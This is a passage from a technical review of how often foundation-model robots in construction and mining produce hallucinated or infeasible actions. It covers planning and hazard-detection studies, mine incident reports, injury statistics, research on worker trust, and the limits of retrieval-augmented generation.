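Naderi and colleagues describe one painter plan from each design. The one-agent plan called suitable functions for navigating, detecting surfaces and applying material, but it put waterproofing stain on the wall instead of the plywood. It also had the robot pick up the paint tray and put it down unused, without ever using a roller or brush. The two-agent plan put paint on the floor. The three-agent plan chose the right surface but left out steps for covering it properly. Only the four-agent plan treated the plywood in a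 sensible order with the right tools.

The one-agent plan's worst mistake involved a real wall that the robot could probably have painted, so HEAL's test for invented objects would not have caught the mistake. The robot had received only a job title, and a human painter given the same instruction might have asked which surface to paint.

The positions in the code are a clearer case of hallucination. The robot's functions required spatial data that the image didn't provide, and the models in all four designs made it up. Code of this kind might, for example, send the gripper to a point 1.2 metres ahead when nobody had measured where the paint can stood. If that point is behind the wall, the action is also infeasible. Extra agents helped little, and three did no better than one on executability. Even the editor could hardly have corrected an invented position, because it had no measurements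 to compare it with.

The researchers blame the models' poor understanding of three-dimensional space, but missing input probably contributed too. The planners worked from a still image, although the robot carried a laser scanner. Giving the planners measured positions might have prevented many of these errors without a better model.

The scores are also a poor guide to planners of late 2026, because GPT-4o, Llama 3 and this version of MiniCPM all date from 2024. Spatial judgement is still a weakness, though, as GPT-6 Astra's results on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* showed.

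### The same model without coordinates to invent

GPT-4o did much better in a design that did not require it to give a position. In *Task-Aware Positioning for Improvisational Tasks in Mobile Construction Robots*, Jang, Baek and Lee (2026) used it to direct a four-legged robot around an office building that stood in for an indoor construction site. Typical orders were to inspect an open toolbox in a certain room, or the fire extinguisher without a yellow tag. Ordinary software read the room labels on a construction drawing and converted them to positions on the robot's map, so GPT-4o only had to choose a label. Once the robot was in the right area, GPT-4o used the camera images to choose simple movements, such as a left turn.

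A task succeeded if the robot faced the right object from within a metre and GPT-4o recognised that the task was finished. The robot succeeded in 95 of 103 tasks (92.2%). In the eight failures, it stopped too far away three times, went to the wrong object twice, and once each chose the wrong zone, failed to find its target and failed to recognise that it had succeeded. It went to the wrong place or object in about 3% of tasks, an error that would matter more for a robot delivering bricks than for one looking at a toolbox. Each session gave the robot one to three tasks in sequence, so failures added up, and only 37 of 45 sessions had none.

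The two GPT-4o results aren't directly comparable, because finding a fire extinguisher is simpler than planning a paint job. They still suggest that engineers can avoid many invented positions by not asking the model for positions. The tests also measured only whether the robot could find an object that was there, not what it would do if someone had taken the extinguisher away.

### Sharing out work among several robots

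*Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave the model an even narrower role. A person describes a change on site, such as a late delivery, in ordinary language. The language model identifies the kind of change and extracts the details, and a conventional optimisation program then works out which robot does what and when.

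The researchers tested six models on 500 written descriptions, each containing one to five changes:

| Model | Kinds of change identified | Details correct | Descriptions with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 98.2% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.9% | 96.1% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 79.3% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 96.5% | 77.9% | 51.4% |
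| Claude Haiku | 96.2% | 74.9% | 45.4% |

Every model nearly always recognised the kind of change, but the weaker ones got details wrong, such as a task's duration or the type of robot. GPT-4.1 made at least one mistake in 12 of the 500 descriptions and Claude Haiku in 273. Descriptions with more changes gave more chances for error, and the three weakest models often scored below 40% on the longer descriptions.

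A wrong detail can be hard to notice afterwards. If a supervisor writes that drilling will take two hours but the model records half an hour, the optimiser will produce a consistent schedule that sends the next robot into the room while the first is still drilling. Checking the schedule's logic would not reveal the error, because the mistake is in the drilling time given to the optimiser.

These percentages measure how well the models read text. Deng and colleagues also ran schedules in a simulator, where robots carried window frames, but they didn't model the workers. Once a robot had put a frame down, the software moved it into the wall. The researchers add that vaguer and more informal descriptions need further study, and a busy supervisor would probably type descriptions of that kind.

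### Programs for an excavator and its trucks

Heavy machines that work together have to wait for one another. *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees* (Tsutsumi, Itsuka and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write behaviour trees, which are programs that check conditions and start, stop or repeat actions accordingly. The model first lists the actions and the conditions for each, written as true-or-false flags. One flag might record whether the excavator has returned to its starting pose. The model then writes a behaviour tree for each machine.

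A truck's tree keeps checking the flag before the truck drives up to be loaded, and interrupts the drive if the flag changes. The truck could arrive under a moving bucket if the model leaves the flag out, and both machines could wait forever if the flag never becomes true. The paths and joint positions come from a database, so here too the model has few coordinates to invent.

The team tested 30 instructions in a simulator, 15 for a single machine and 15 for an excavator working with one or two dump trucks. A plan succeeded if the machines carried out the instruction without colliding, getting stuck waiting for each other or acting out of turn. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each succeeded on all 15 single-machine instructions and 14 of the multi-machine ones. The open model gpt-oss:120b succeeded on 14 single-machine instructions but only one multi-machine instruction.

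In these tests, a person could correct the model once at each of the two stages. Without corrections, gpt-oss:120b succeeded on six single-machine instructions and no coordinated ones. Tsutsumi and colleagues give no uncorrected results for the two stronger models, so those models' success rates don't show how reliably they plan without human help.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed only on an instruction for four trips with two trucks, where the plan grew so long that the model reached its output limit. Redundant flags were a more common flaw, but they made the programs longer without making them fail. GPT-5.2 produced an average of 1.4 redundant flags per coordinated instruction, often because it created new flags for a repeated cycle instead of reusing the old ones.

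One failure in 15 instructions rules out only failure rates above about 28% at 95% confidence, so the test is too small to establish a low failure rate. The team also ran one plan, written by GPT-5, on a real excavator and dump truck. The machines dug, loaded and dumped soil once without getting in each other's way. This shows that the method can work on heavy machinery, but one success gives almost no information about how often it would fail.

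### Missed hazards and invented hazards

Vision-language models used to inspect sites can miss a hazard or report one that doesn't exist. These errors lead to a wrong action only if a robot acts on them. For instance, an excavator might keep swinging because the software missed a worker beside it, or stop because the software wrongly labeled a distant worker as in danger.

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) shows why missed hazards and false alarms need separate counts. The study used 355 pairs of construction photographs, edited so that the same worker stood close to an excavator in one and well clear of it in the other. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, answered "hazard" for every picture, so it missed no hazards but falsely reported one in 100% of the safe scenes. Another small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, falsely reported one in 74% of them.

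Both models had the information they needed. Zhou trained a simple classifier on their internal activations, and it could tell near from far with scores of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To explain why the answers were still wrong, Zhou breaks down the model's hazard score for an image $x$:

$$S(x) = b + \Delta\, r(x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the worker is near the machine and 0 if the worker is far away, $b$ is the average score for a distant worker, $\Delta$ is the average rise in the score when the worker is near rather than far away, and $\varepsilon$ is leftover variation. The model answers "hazard" whenever the score is above zero. If $b$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is 1, a distant worker scores 2 and a nearby one scores 3, so the model ranks the two scenes correctly and flags both as hazards.

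The high value of $b$ seems to come from having a worker and an excavator in the same picture. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's hazard rate fell to 11%. Adding a worker at a safe distance raised the score more than then moving the worker close to the machine did, by a factor of 2.4 in Qwen and 3.2 in InternVL. This is stronger evidence of co-occurrence bias than HEAL's laundry example, because Zhou changed the arrangement while keeping the objects the same.

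Making Qwen's answer depend on its internal distance signal raised the share of safe scenes it cleared from 36% to 58%, with no change in the detection rate for real hazards. The remaining false alarms would still make it a poor choice for stopping an excavator. Larger models may do much better, and the test used edited photographs, which are an imperfect substitute for a live camera.

A combination of models did better in a laboratory. In *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) sent a four-legged robot past staged hazards, such as an unsecured ladder, bricks in a walkway and an extension cord lying in water. A vision-language model described each camera frame, a language model turned the relevant safety regulations into specific checks, and the vision-language model used those checks to judge the frame safe or unsafe. Another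 language model wrote the report.

The researchers scored 442 frames, taken one second apart, from three scenarios of increasing difficulty. The system missed 7.8% of the unsafe frames in the easiest scenario, 14.1% in the next and 21.4% in the hardest. GPT-4o missed 12.8%, 18.3% and 23.8%. The harder scenarios had fewer warning signs and less familiar hazards, such as a person standing on a lift table made for materials. A sign about falling makes the test easier because a model can read it without recognising the danger. In the easiest scenario, the system also flagged 16 of 70 safe frames as unsafe.

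One false alarm began when the vision-language model mistook a blue water container for a paint can and described it as sitting on a rolling stand that was actually behind it. The language model then correctly retrieved a rule about storing liquids on such stands, and the final report listed a hazardous-materials violation. This mistake could mislead only the report's reader, but a robot told to remove hazardous materials might have gone to collect a paint can that didn't exist.

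The number of frames makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A robot that takes ten seconds to pass a ladder records ten frames of the same ladder, so they aren't ten independent tests. A miss in one frame is less serious if the system flags the ladder in the next.

### Video from one mine

*MonitorVLM* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest error counts from mining. It describes a system that checks recorded surveillance video against 40 safety rules, one of which forbids standing in the path of a moving equipment boom. The researchers trained a large version of Qwen2.5-VL on recordings from surface and underground areas of one mine, then tested it on other videos from the same mine. Each of the 2,055 test samples consisted of three frames taken a second apart.

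The system identified the right rule in 1,274 of the 1,422 samples with a violation and failed in the other 148 (10.4%). Some of those failures were alarms that named the wrong rule, so the system missed fewer than 10.4% of violations entirely. It falsely reported a violation in 95 of the 633 samples without one (15.0%).

About 93% of the system's alarms were correct (a precision of 93.06%), but 69% of the test samples contained a violation, far more than one would expect in ordinary footage. If only 100 of 10,000 samples from a normal week contained one, a system with the same error rates would catch about 90 of them and raise about 1,490 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. The system may raise false alarms less often on ordinary footage than it did on the test samples, but the published precision can't be assumed to hold at a working mine.

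Poor or excessive light accounted for 43% of the errors, awkward camera positions for 25%, blocked views for 23% and overlapping workers for 9%. The system missed helmets and safety belts in shadow or glare, and sometimes mistook a headlamp for an electronic device. It enlarges and sharpens distant workers in one of the three frames, which raised the share of violations it identified by about 7 percentage points. Wu and colleagues warn that sharpening can also produce misleading details of small items such as helmets and harnesses. An invented harness would hide a real hazard, so this kind of hallucination can cause misses as well as false alarms.

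General models that weren't trained on the mine's data did worse, with GPT-4o identifying 61% of the violations and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 55%. When Qwen-VL-Max drafted the annotations for the training data, safety experts had to correct 31% of them, including one that described smoking as using a phone. The researchers haven't tested their system at a second mine, where the cameras, lighting and machines would differ. The system needs about 18 seconds per sample on eight high-end processors, which is acceptable for reviewing recordings but much too slow to stop a loader.

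### Why the figures don't combine into one error rate

An average of these results would mean nothing, because the tests count different things:

| Study | One trial | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naderi and colleagues, planning | A written plan | No pass mark, only a score | About 55% on executability for GPT-4o |
| Jang and colleagues | An order to find an object | Not reaching it, or not recognising success | 7.8% |
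| Deng and colleagues | A written description of changes | Any wrong detail | 2.4% to 54.6% |
| Tsutsumi and colleagues | A coordinated instruction, with human corrections | A collision, a deadlock, an action out of turn or an unfulfilled instruction | 6.7% for the two best models |
| Zhou | An edited photograph of a safe scene | A false alarm | 74% and 100% |
| Naderi and colleagues, inspection | A frame showing a hazard | Labelling it safe | 7.8% to 21.4% |
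| Wu and colleagues | Three frames showing a violation | A miss or the wrong rule | 10.4% |

Many of the errors in the table, such as stopping 1.2 metres from a fire extinguisher, are neither hallucinated nor infeasible actions. A plan with an invented position might get a fair score, but an otherwise perfect answer counts as a failure if a single duration is wrong.

Strict scoring can also make models look much worse. *MineCEraft* (2026) tested models on 723 building tasks in the game Minecraft. A structure passed only if it met every criterion, and no model passed more than 40% of the tasks. Researchers also choose test cases to expose particular weaknesses, so the mix of easy and hard cases is a poor guide to a normal working day.

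Even with a reliable error rate per plan, an engineer couldn't calculate a rate per hour without knowing how often the work changes enough to require a new plan. If 1% of plans contain a serious error, a machine that needs four new plans an hour would receive a bad one every 25 hours on average, while a machine that needs one plan per ten-hour shift would receive one every 1,000 hours.

### The missing field data

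Robots have carried out missions in real mines, but those missions don't necessarily test a foundation model. The system in *OmniPlanner* (2026) guided a flying robot and a ground robot through an abandoned underground mine. It plans paths from the shape of the space, the slope of the ground and areas that the robot must avoid, so its success is little evidence of how often a language model would invent a step.

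*Towards Spatial Perception for Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Subterranean Mining Environments* (2026) describes a system that uses CLIPSeg to find minerals that an operator names, without any training on images from the mine. CLIPSeg is a model that marks the parts of an image matching a written prompt. The system is meant to give a planner a compact description that it can act on directly, so a false match could send a robot to the wrong place.

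*Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (2025) describes a year of field missions in which flying and ground robots with language-model planners had to work out their subtasks from incomplete instructions in partly or wholly unknown places. Bedrock has not yet published a record of interventions for its construction excavators.

No public rate of hallucinated or infeasible actions per operating hour is known for construction or mining robots. Mining companies, equipment makers or regulators may hold the records needed to calculate one. They would have to show how many hours the model was in control, how often a person or safety function stopped the machine, and what the model had commanded each time. Without the model's commands, an investigator couldn't tell whether a hallucinated obstacle or a dirty sensor had caused a stop.

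## What can a wrong action do to people nearby?

An error in a robot's software injures someone only if several other things happen too. Suppose a delivery robot's software labels a doorway as clear while a plasterer is kneeling in it. The planner therefore routes the robot through the doorway, the controller starts the wheels, the plasterer doesn't hear the robot coming, and it runs over his foot. Interrupting any of these steps prevents the injury, for instance if the plasterer gets up in time. An infeasible action, such as the 900 kg lift, can cause harm even when none of the robot's information is false.

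The chance that one decision injures someone is

$$P(\text{injury}) = P(E)\,P(M\mid E)\,P(X\mid E,M)\,P(I\mid E,M,X)$$

where $E$ is a wrong output, $M$ means that the machine carries it out, $X$ that a person is in the way, and $I$ that the contact causes an injury. With made-up values of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 5, one decision in a million injures someone. A fleet that makes 20,000 decisions a day would then hurt somebody about every 50 days.

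The average can be misleading because the same conditions often raise several of these factors at once. At a shift change, a crowded corridor might make errors ten times as common and put people in the way four times as often, which would make the risk per decision forty times as high.

The same chain looks different for each machine:

| Machine | Wrong output | Movement | Person exposed | Possible injury |
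|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small inspection robot | The top of a staircase labelled as flat floor | The robot tumbles down the stairs | Someone climbing them | A broken leg |
| Robot carrying blocks | An occupied doorway labelled as clear | The robot drives through | A kneeling plasterer | A crushed foot |
| Excavator | A worker beside the trench missed | The bucket swings across | A pipelayer | Fatal crushing |
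| Haul truck | A braking command that comes too late for a wet ramp | The truck slides into the oncoming lane | The driver of a pickup | A fatal collision |

### Mass, speed and height

A moving machine's kinetic energy is $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$, so it doubles when the machine's mass doubles and quadruples when its speed doubles. A 15 kg inspection robot walking at 1.5 metres per second has about 17 joules. A delivery robot that weighs a tonne with its load has 1,125 joules at the same speed, and a 400-tonne haul truck at 40 km/h has about 25 million. A slow machine can still seriously injure someone if its motors keep pushing after contact. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe-injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of them, and those injuries were mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

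Lifting a load stores energy as well. A 20 kg block that falls 6 metres lands at about 39 km/h with nearly 1,200 joules of kinetic energy, slightly more than the loaded delivery robot has at walking pace. This danger remains after the machine stops, because a suspended load can keep swinging over people.

Speed also determines how early a machine has to react. Its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

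where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration. At 40 km/h, with a one-second delay and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a truck needs about 42 metres. If rain halves the deceleration, it needs about 73. A command to stop within 50 metres would therefore be feasible on the dry ramp and infeasible on the wet one.

In the week to 28 December 2025, five autonomous haul trucks slid into the oncoming lane, one of them for about 123 metres, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025). Trucks not listed as autonomous also slid that week, and one of them hit another truck.

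An ordinary movement can be fatal on unstable ground. *September 8, 2025 Fatality* (2025), from the US mine safety regulator MSHA, describes a haul truck that was dumping material at the top of a stockpile when the ground failed beneath it. The truck overturned onto its cab and the driver died. A model that misidentified a soft edge as firm ground could cause an excavator to overturn in the same way. Even with no operator in the cab, the excavator could hit a crew working below.

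Blind areas shorten the time people have to react. The Government of British Columbia's *Investigation Summary* (2024) describes a collision between a haul truck and a light vehicle at a junction of six roads. Dust and a driver-side pillar obstructed the view, and investigators believe the truck became visible only seconds before the impact. Extra cameras can cover the area behind a pillar, but dust affects cameras too, and a vision-language model might describe the hidden stretch of road as empty.

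### Missed hazards and failed tasks

A robot can endanger people without hitting them, for instance when its inspection report misses an unguarded edge and a crew trusts the report. A robot that stops as a precaution because its software is uncertain can also be a danger, for example if it blocks the only staircase during a fire.

People also approach a machine when it fails a task. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss at a mine in Western Australia, where a communications trailer failed and two autonomous haul trucks stopped. The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection and the control system was keeping a protective bubble around those vehicles. Staff thought the trucks themselves had lost connection and couldn't resume work, and two operators went to recover them by hand.

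When staff deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles, the bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns and resumed their last command just as two operators were about to board. One operator climbed into a cab and took control, and the other got out of the second truck's path. Nobody had checked the lights showing which mode the trucks were in. A robot run by a foundation model could create the same danger, especially if the crew can't tell why it stopped and so can't predict when it will start again.

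In similar cases, autonomous machines have hit equipment and people. Mining Monthly's *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* describes a truck at a Queensland coal mine that hit an excavator after communications returned while the excavator's operator was outside the cab. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* mentions an autonomous forklift that struck workers who were dealing with a piece of plastic in its way. Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) reports 41 deaths. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the person, often during maintenance.

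### Collisions in regulators' reports

On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine in Australia reversed into a 120-tonne excavator with an operator in the cab. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the bulldozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres into the base of a rock face, then hit it several more times as it continued towards its programmed GPS position. The bulldozer stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, once its control system detected five seconds of track slip. The excavator operator was unhurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

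The control system had no record of the excavator's position because the mine had not installed one of the excavator's two tracking systems and a damaged sensor had disabled the other. A bank of earth that should have separated the machines ended just before the dozer's lane. The excavator operator thought all the dozers had moved elsewhere during the lunch break, and the remote operator was looking at a different dozer's screen. The control system lacked data rather than hallucinating, but the result was the same as if a planner had falsely reported that the lane was clear.

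WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes another collision in Western Australia, in which an autonomous truck turned across the path of a water cart at night. The turning loop was in the control system, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground, and the cart's driver didn't know the truck's route. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

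The Government of British Columbia reported that in late June 2026 a light vehicle drove into the path of a loaded autonomous truck at an intersection, and the truck stopped about 3 metres away. Its summary for the week to 1 March 2026 lists five autonomous trucks that slid or spun and an unauthorised vehicle that entered an autonomous zone. The summaries don't give the number of trucks or the hours they worked, so it isn't possible to tell from them whether autonomous trucks slide more often than others. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) treats collisions between autonomous and staffed machines as foreseeable events that mines must plan for.

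None of these reports traces an injury to a foundation model. The Wilpinjong dozer was following a programmed mission, and the truck that hit the water cart was following an assigned route. These incidents were failures of conventional automation, caused by missing data, poor communication and the limits of braking.

These reports document no injuries involving foundation-model robots, but this is weak evidence of safety because few such robots have worked near people for long. Such an injury would also be hard to find in the records, since an inspector could record a hallucinated action simply as a collision. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that investigators in Washington State search injury records by keyword, and that a standard classification for robot-related injuries would help.

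The conventional incidents are still a good guide to what happens when a heavy machine hits something, and to who is likely to be nearby. They are a much weaker guide to how often a foundation model would cause a collision. An engineer could trace the Wilpinjong dozer's movement to its programmed destination, but a model might respond to an object that was never there, and respond differently the next time.

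### Deaths and injuries in work with human operators

Construction Dive reported from federal figures that 1,034 construction workers died on the job in the United States in 2024. Transportation incidents caused 244 of these deaths, and contact with equipment, materials or other objects caused 161, according to Construction Owners' *Construction deaths fall in 2024*. Neither category exactly matches "struck-by" injuries, because a pedestrian hit by a vehicle counts as a transportation death.

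The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) gives more detail, but for all industries together. Propelled, falling or suspended objects killed 357 workers, and powered equipment that was running killed 213. Vehicles hit and killed 369 workers on foot, up from 310 in 2023.

In construction alone, struck-by incidents caused 150 deaths and 14,000 nonfatal injuries in 2020, according to CDC's *Struck-By Injuries in the Construction Sector* (2023). CPWR's *Fatal and Nonfatal Struck-By Injuries in the Construction Industry, 2011–2019* (2021) reports 20,600 nonfatal injuries from such incidents in 2019, about a quarter of all nonfatal injuries in the industry. The pandemic may explain some of the drop between 2019 and 2020.

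Mining has fewer deaths but a much smaller workforce. Deaths rose from 28 in 2024 to 33 in 2025, according to North American Mining's *MSHA reported 33 fatalities in 2025* (2026), though Megaproject (2026) puts the 2024 total at 26. Megaproject attributes 13 of the 33 deaths to powered haulage, which includes haul trucks and conveyors, and another six to machinery. Over the same period, Bloomberg Law's *Mining Injury Rate Hit Low in 2025 During Coal Production Push* (2026) reported that the overall injury rate fell to a ten-year low. A falling injury rate therefore doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, even when a robot maker cites it as evidence of safety.

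People operated nearly all the machines in these figures, though the data don't separate machines by type of control. The figures are therefore a rough baseline that automation would have to improve on.

### Trust after success, failure and apology

People's trust in a robot partly determines how close they stand to it and how carefully they check its plans. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) studied that trust with 30 students in a laboratory. The robot had four legs, an arm, a screen and a speaker. In one task, it fetched foam bricks for a wall the student was building. In the other, it went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left.

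In each task the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, as the researchers had scripted, and afterwards showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. After each event, the students filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire and gave an overall estimate of their trust. They also said whether they would give the robot another task. Average trust was 65.3 out of 100 before they had worked with it, and then changed as follows:

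| Moment | Delivery | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After time to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Students regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. They all received the apology, so the experiment didn't measure how much trust would have returned without it. Their ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication recovered more than their ratings of its competence, which makes sense because an apology doesn't fix the robot's software. After one failure, 90% of the students would give the robot another task, but only 63% would after two.

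The foam bricks also posed no danger to the students, so their answers about using the robot again don't show whether they would work beneath its load. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the sample doesn't represent construction workers and that a laboratory lacks a site's noise, congestion and time pressure.

Loss of trust also depends on the kind of failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times. Trust fell less when the robot repeated the same failure than when it failed in different ways. People also rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its failures. A foundation-model robot might lose trust quickly because it can fail in different ways, such as hallucinating a hoist and then misjudging a doorway. It can acknowledge only the errors that its software detects.

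### When trust and accuracy separate

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. A conventional planner produced only correct plans, while the researchers arranged for half of GPT-4o's plans to be correct. In one version, participants could choose a line and have GPT-4o rewrite its plan from there.

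Participants' average trust in GPT-4o ended at 3.85 out of 7 without rewriting and 4.45 with it. They correctly judged an average of 1.52 of the two ordinary plans and 1.38 of the two rewritten ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence of a problem. But any extra trust would have been misplaced, because the same model did the rewriting and still got half the plans wrong.

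Explanations raised the number of correct judgements to 1.76 without raising trust. This is weaker support for explanations than it seems, because the explanations told participants whether the plan was right before they accepted or rejected it, while participants judging plans without explanations had to decide first. On a site, the crew has to judge the model's plans because nobody can reliably label the wrong ones beforehand.

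Too much trust in a robot can outweigh an improvement in its model. Suppose 4% of a planner's plans are dangerous and a wary supervisor catches three-quarters of them, so 1% of all plans are dangerous and get through. If a better planner lowers the dangerous share to 2%, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only a quarter of those, 1.5% get through. A bricklayer who has watched a robot stop for people a hundred times may also stop looking up when it approaches.

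Too little trust causes different accidents. Workers who expect a delivery robot to fail may carry blocks up a ladder themselves or walk into its path to take over. They may also ignore its warnings after many false alarms. In the Western Australian near miss, investigators thought earlier communication faults might have desensitised the operators to the hazard. Supervising a robot can also be a strain. In *Human Responses to Failure and Task Pace in Construction Human-Robot Collaboration*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that a robot's failure rate and pace affected the mental and emotional state of 11 people supervising it in a laboratory.

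Workers are safest when their trust in a machine matches what it can do in the current situation. That trust is hard to judge with a foundation model, because the model may become less reliable in an unfamiliar situation without any visible change in its behaviour.

### Taking people out of danger

The case for automation is strong where the operator is the person most at risk. MSHA's *October 28, 2025 Fatality* (2025) describes the death of a miner whose haul truck went over a berm into a water-filled pit, and its *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026) describes the death of a miner whose truck collided with another. Neither miner would have died if the trucks had run without drivers. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports a collision on a wet road at the Western Australian mine, where nobody was there to be hurt. *Hazard prevention isn't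 enough. Construction must automate and eliminate danger* (Kleiner, 2026) argues for the same approach on building sites.

Human operators also make the kinds of mistakes that worry critics of autonomous machines. In February 2025, a haul truck driver at the Mt Arthur coal mine reversed towards an excavator before the two operators had established communication, and the truck's tailgate hit the excavator's cab, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Haul truck collides with excavator*. The accident closely resembles the one at Wilpinjong, except that a person was driving instead of a control system.

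However, the people who remain may face more danger. After two accidents with autonomous trucks at Chile's Escondida copper mine in 2025, the workers' union warned that its members still maintain roads and do other jobs near the trucks. BHP replied that it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material is moved in the open pit. *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, by Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, reported both statements. Both could be true, because road maintenance is a different job from moving ore.

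Suppose automation removes 100 hours a day of driving and adds 10 hours of recovery and maintenance work near the trucks. Total harm rises only if an hour of the new work is more than ten times as dangerous as an hour in a cab. That is possible, because someone on foot beside a 400-tonne truck has no cab for protection. A fair comparison would need to count injuries and hours worked for everyone in the area, including mechanics and road crews.

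Automating haulage in a closed pit is probably easier to justify on safety grounds than automating digging on a crowded building site. Driverless trucks can take dozens of drivers out of the pit and leave only a small ground crew. An autonomous excavator removes one operator, who was also watching out for the people nearby, and may leave several pipelayers in the trench. A small robot that inspects a tunnel with a weak roof is easier still to justify, because it can keep a person out from under the rock and can do little harm.

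Guidelines reported by International Coal News do not accept an increase in risk to workers, whatever the justification for introducing the machines. Under that rule, a mine could not justify making its road crew's job more dangerous, even if taking drivers out of their cabs lowered the total risk.

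## Does retrieving documents and site data prevent these errors?

Many bad plans start with a missing fact. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to look up such facts, which could mean fewer bad plans and fewer chances to hurt someone. In a 2026 construction study, retrieval combined with a checklist cut invented hazards from 55% of the model's reports to 6%. The studies with robots are weaker evidence because they mostly measured whether the robot finished its task. Retrieval can also supply a fact that is no longer true.

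### How retrieval works

*ARRC* (Vorobiov, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical retrieval process, built for a robot arm on a laboratory bench. Before the robot starts work, people collect the source material and divide it into short passages, which in ARRC are 50 to 400 tokens long. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.

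When an order arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a query vector $q$. The software compares $q$ with the vector $k_i$ of every passage, using cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,k_i)=\frac{q^{\top}k_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software adds the highest-scoring passages to the prompt, along with the order, a summary of what the camera has detected, the machine's limits and the required format. The language model then writes the plan.

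Suppose the search for the block delivery returns two passages. Friday's entry in the site log records that the crew took down the east hoist and that deliveries now use the goods lift. A page of the robot's manual gives the load limit of 500 kg. If the order also states that each block weighs 20 kg, the planner has enough information to plan one trip with 25 blocks and one with 20.

The log entry changes the probabilities of the next word. If it lowers the score of "hoist" from 3 to −2 and leaves "lift" at 2, the probability of "hoist" falls from 73% to 1.8%. A planner that samples its words at random would still pick the hoist in about one of every 56 plans, while one that always takes the most probable word would pick the lift.

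The planner can apply the load limit only if it has the weight of the blocks. If neither the order nor any retrieved passage gives it, the planner may assume 10 kg per block. The 45 blocks would then seem to weigh 450 kg, within the limit, and the planner would order them as a single load that actually weighs 900 kg.

### When the record is out of date

Now suppose that nobody logged the removal, so the newest entry, from Thursday, still lists the east hoist as in service for taking blocks to the third floor. The planner sends the robot to the hoist. Retrieval may have made this error more likely, because the planner had a 27% chance of choosing the hoist without any record, and Thursday's entry makes it seem a better choice.

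Logging the removal may not be enough if Thursday's entry stays in the index. Cosine similarity depends on a passage's subject and wording, not on whether the passage is still true. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, the order is (0.8, 0.6), Thursday's entry is (0.6, 0.8) and Friday's is (0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1, so each entry's similarity to the order is their dot product, which is 0.96 for Thursday's and 0.80 for Friday's. Thursday's ranks higher because it mentions blocks and the third floor, as the order does. A system that retrieves only one passage would leave out Friday's.

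Engineers can delete superseded entries or restrict the search by date. Every delivery plan needs the load limit and current state of each lift and hoist, so the software can include these few facts in every prompt instead of searching for them.

### What a robot can look up

Each kind of source fills different gaps and fails in its own way:

| Source | What it could add to the block delivery | How it could mislead the planner |
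|---|---|---|
| Manuals and rules | The 500 kg limit | The page is for another version of the robot |
| BIM data | The lift's position and the width of a doorway | The crew built something different, or the model omits temporary equipment |
| Past experience | A note that the ramp is slippery after rain | The crew has since resurfaced the ramp |
| Live site status | A lorry is blocking the ramp | A sensor fails or the connection drops |

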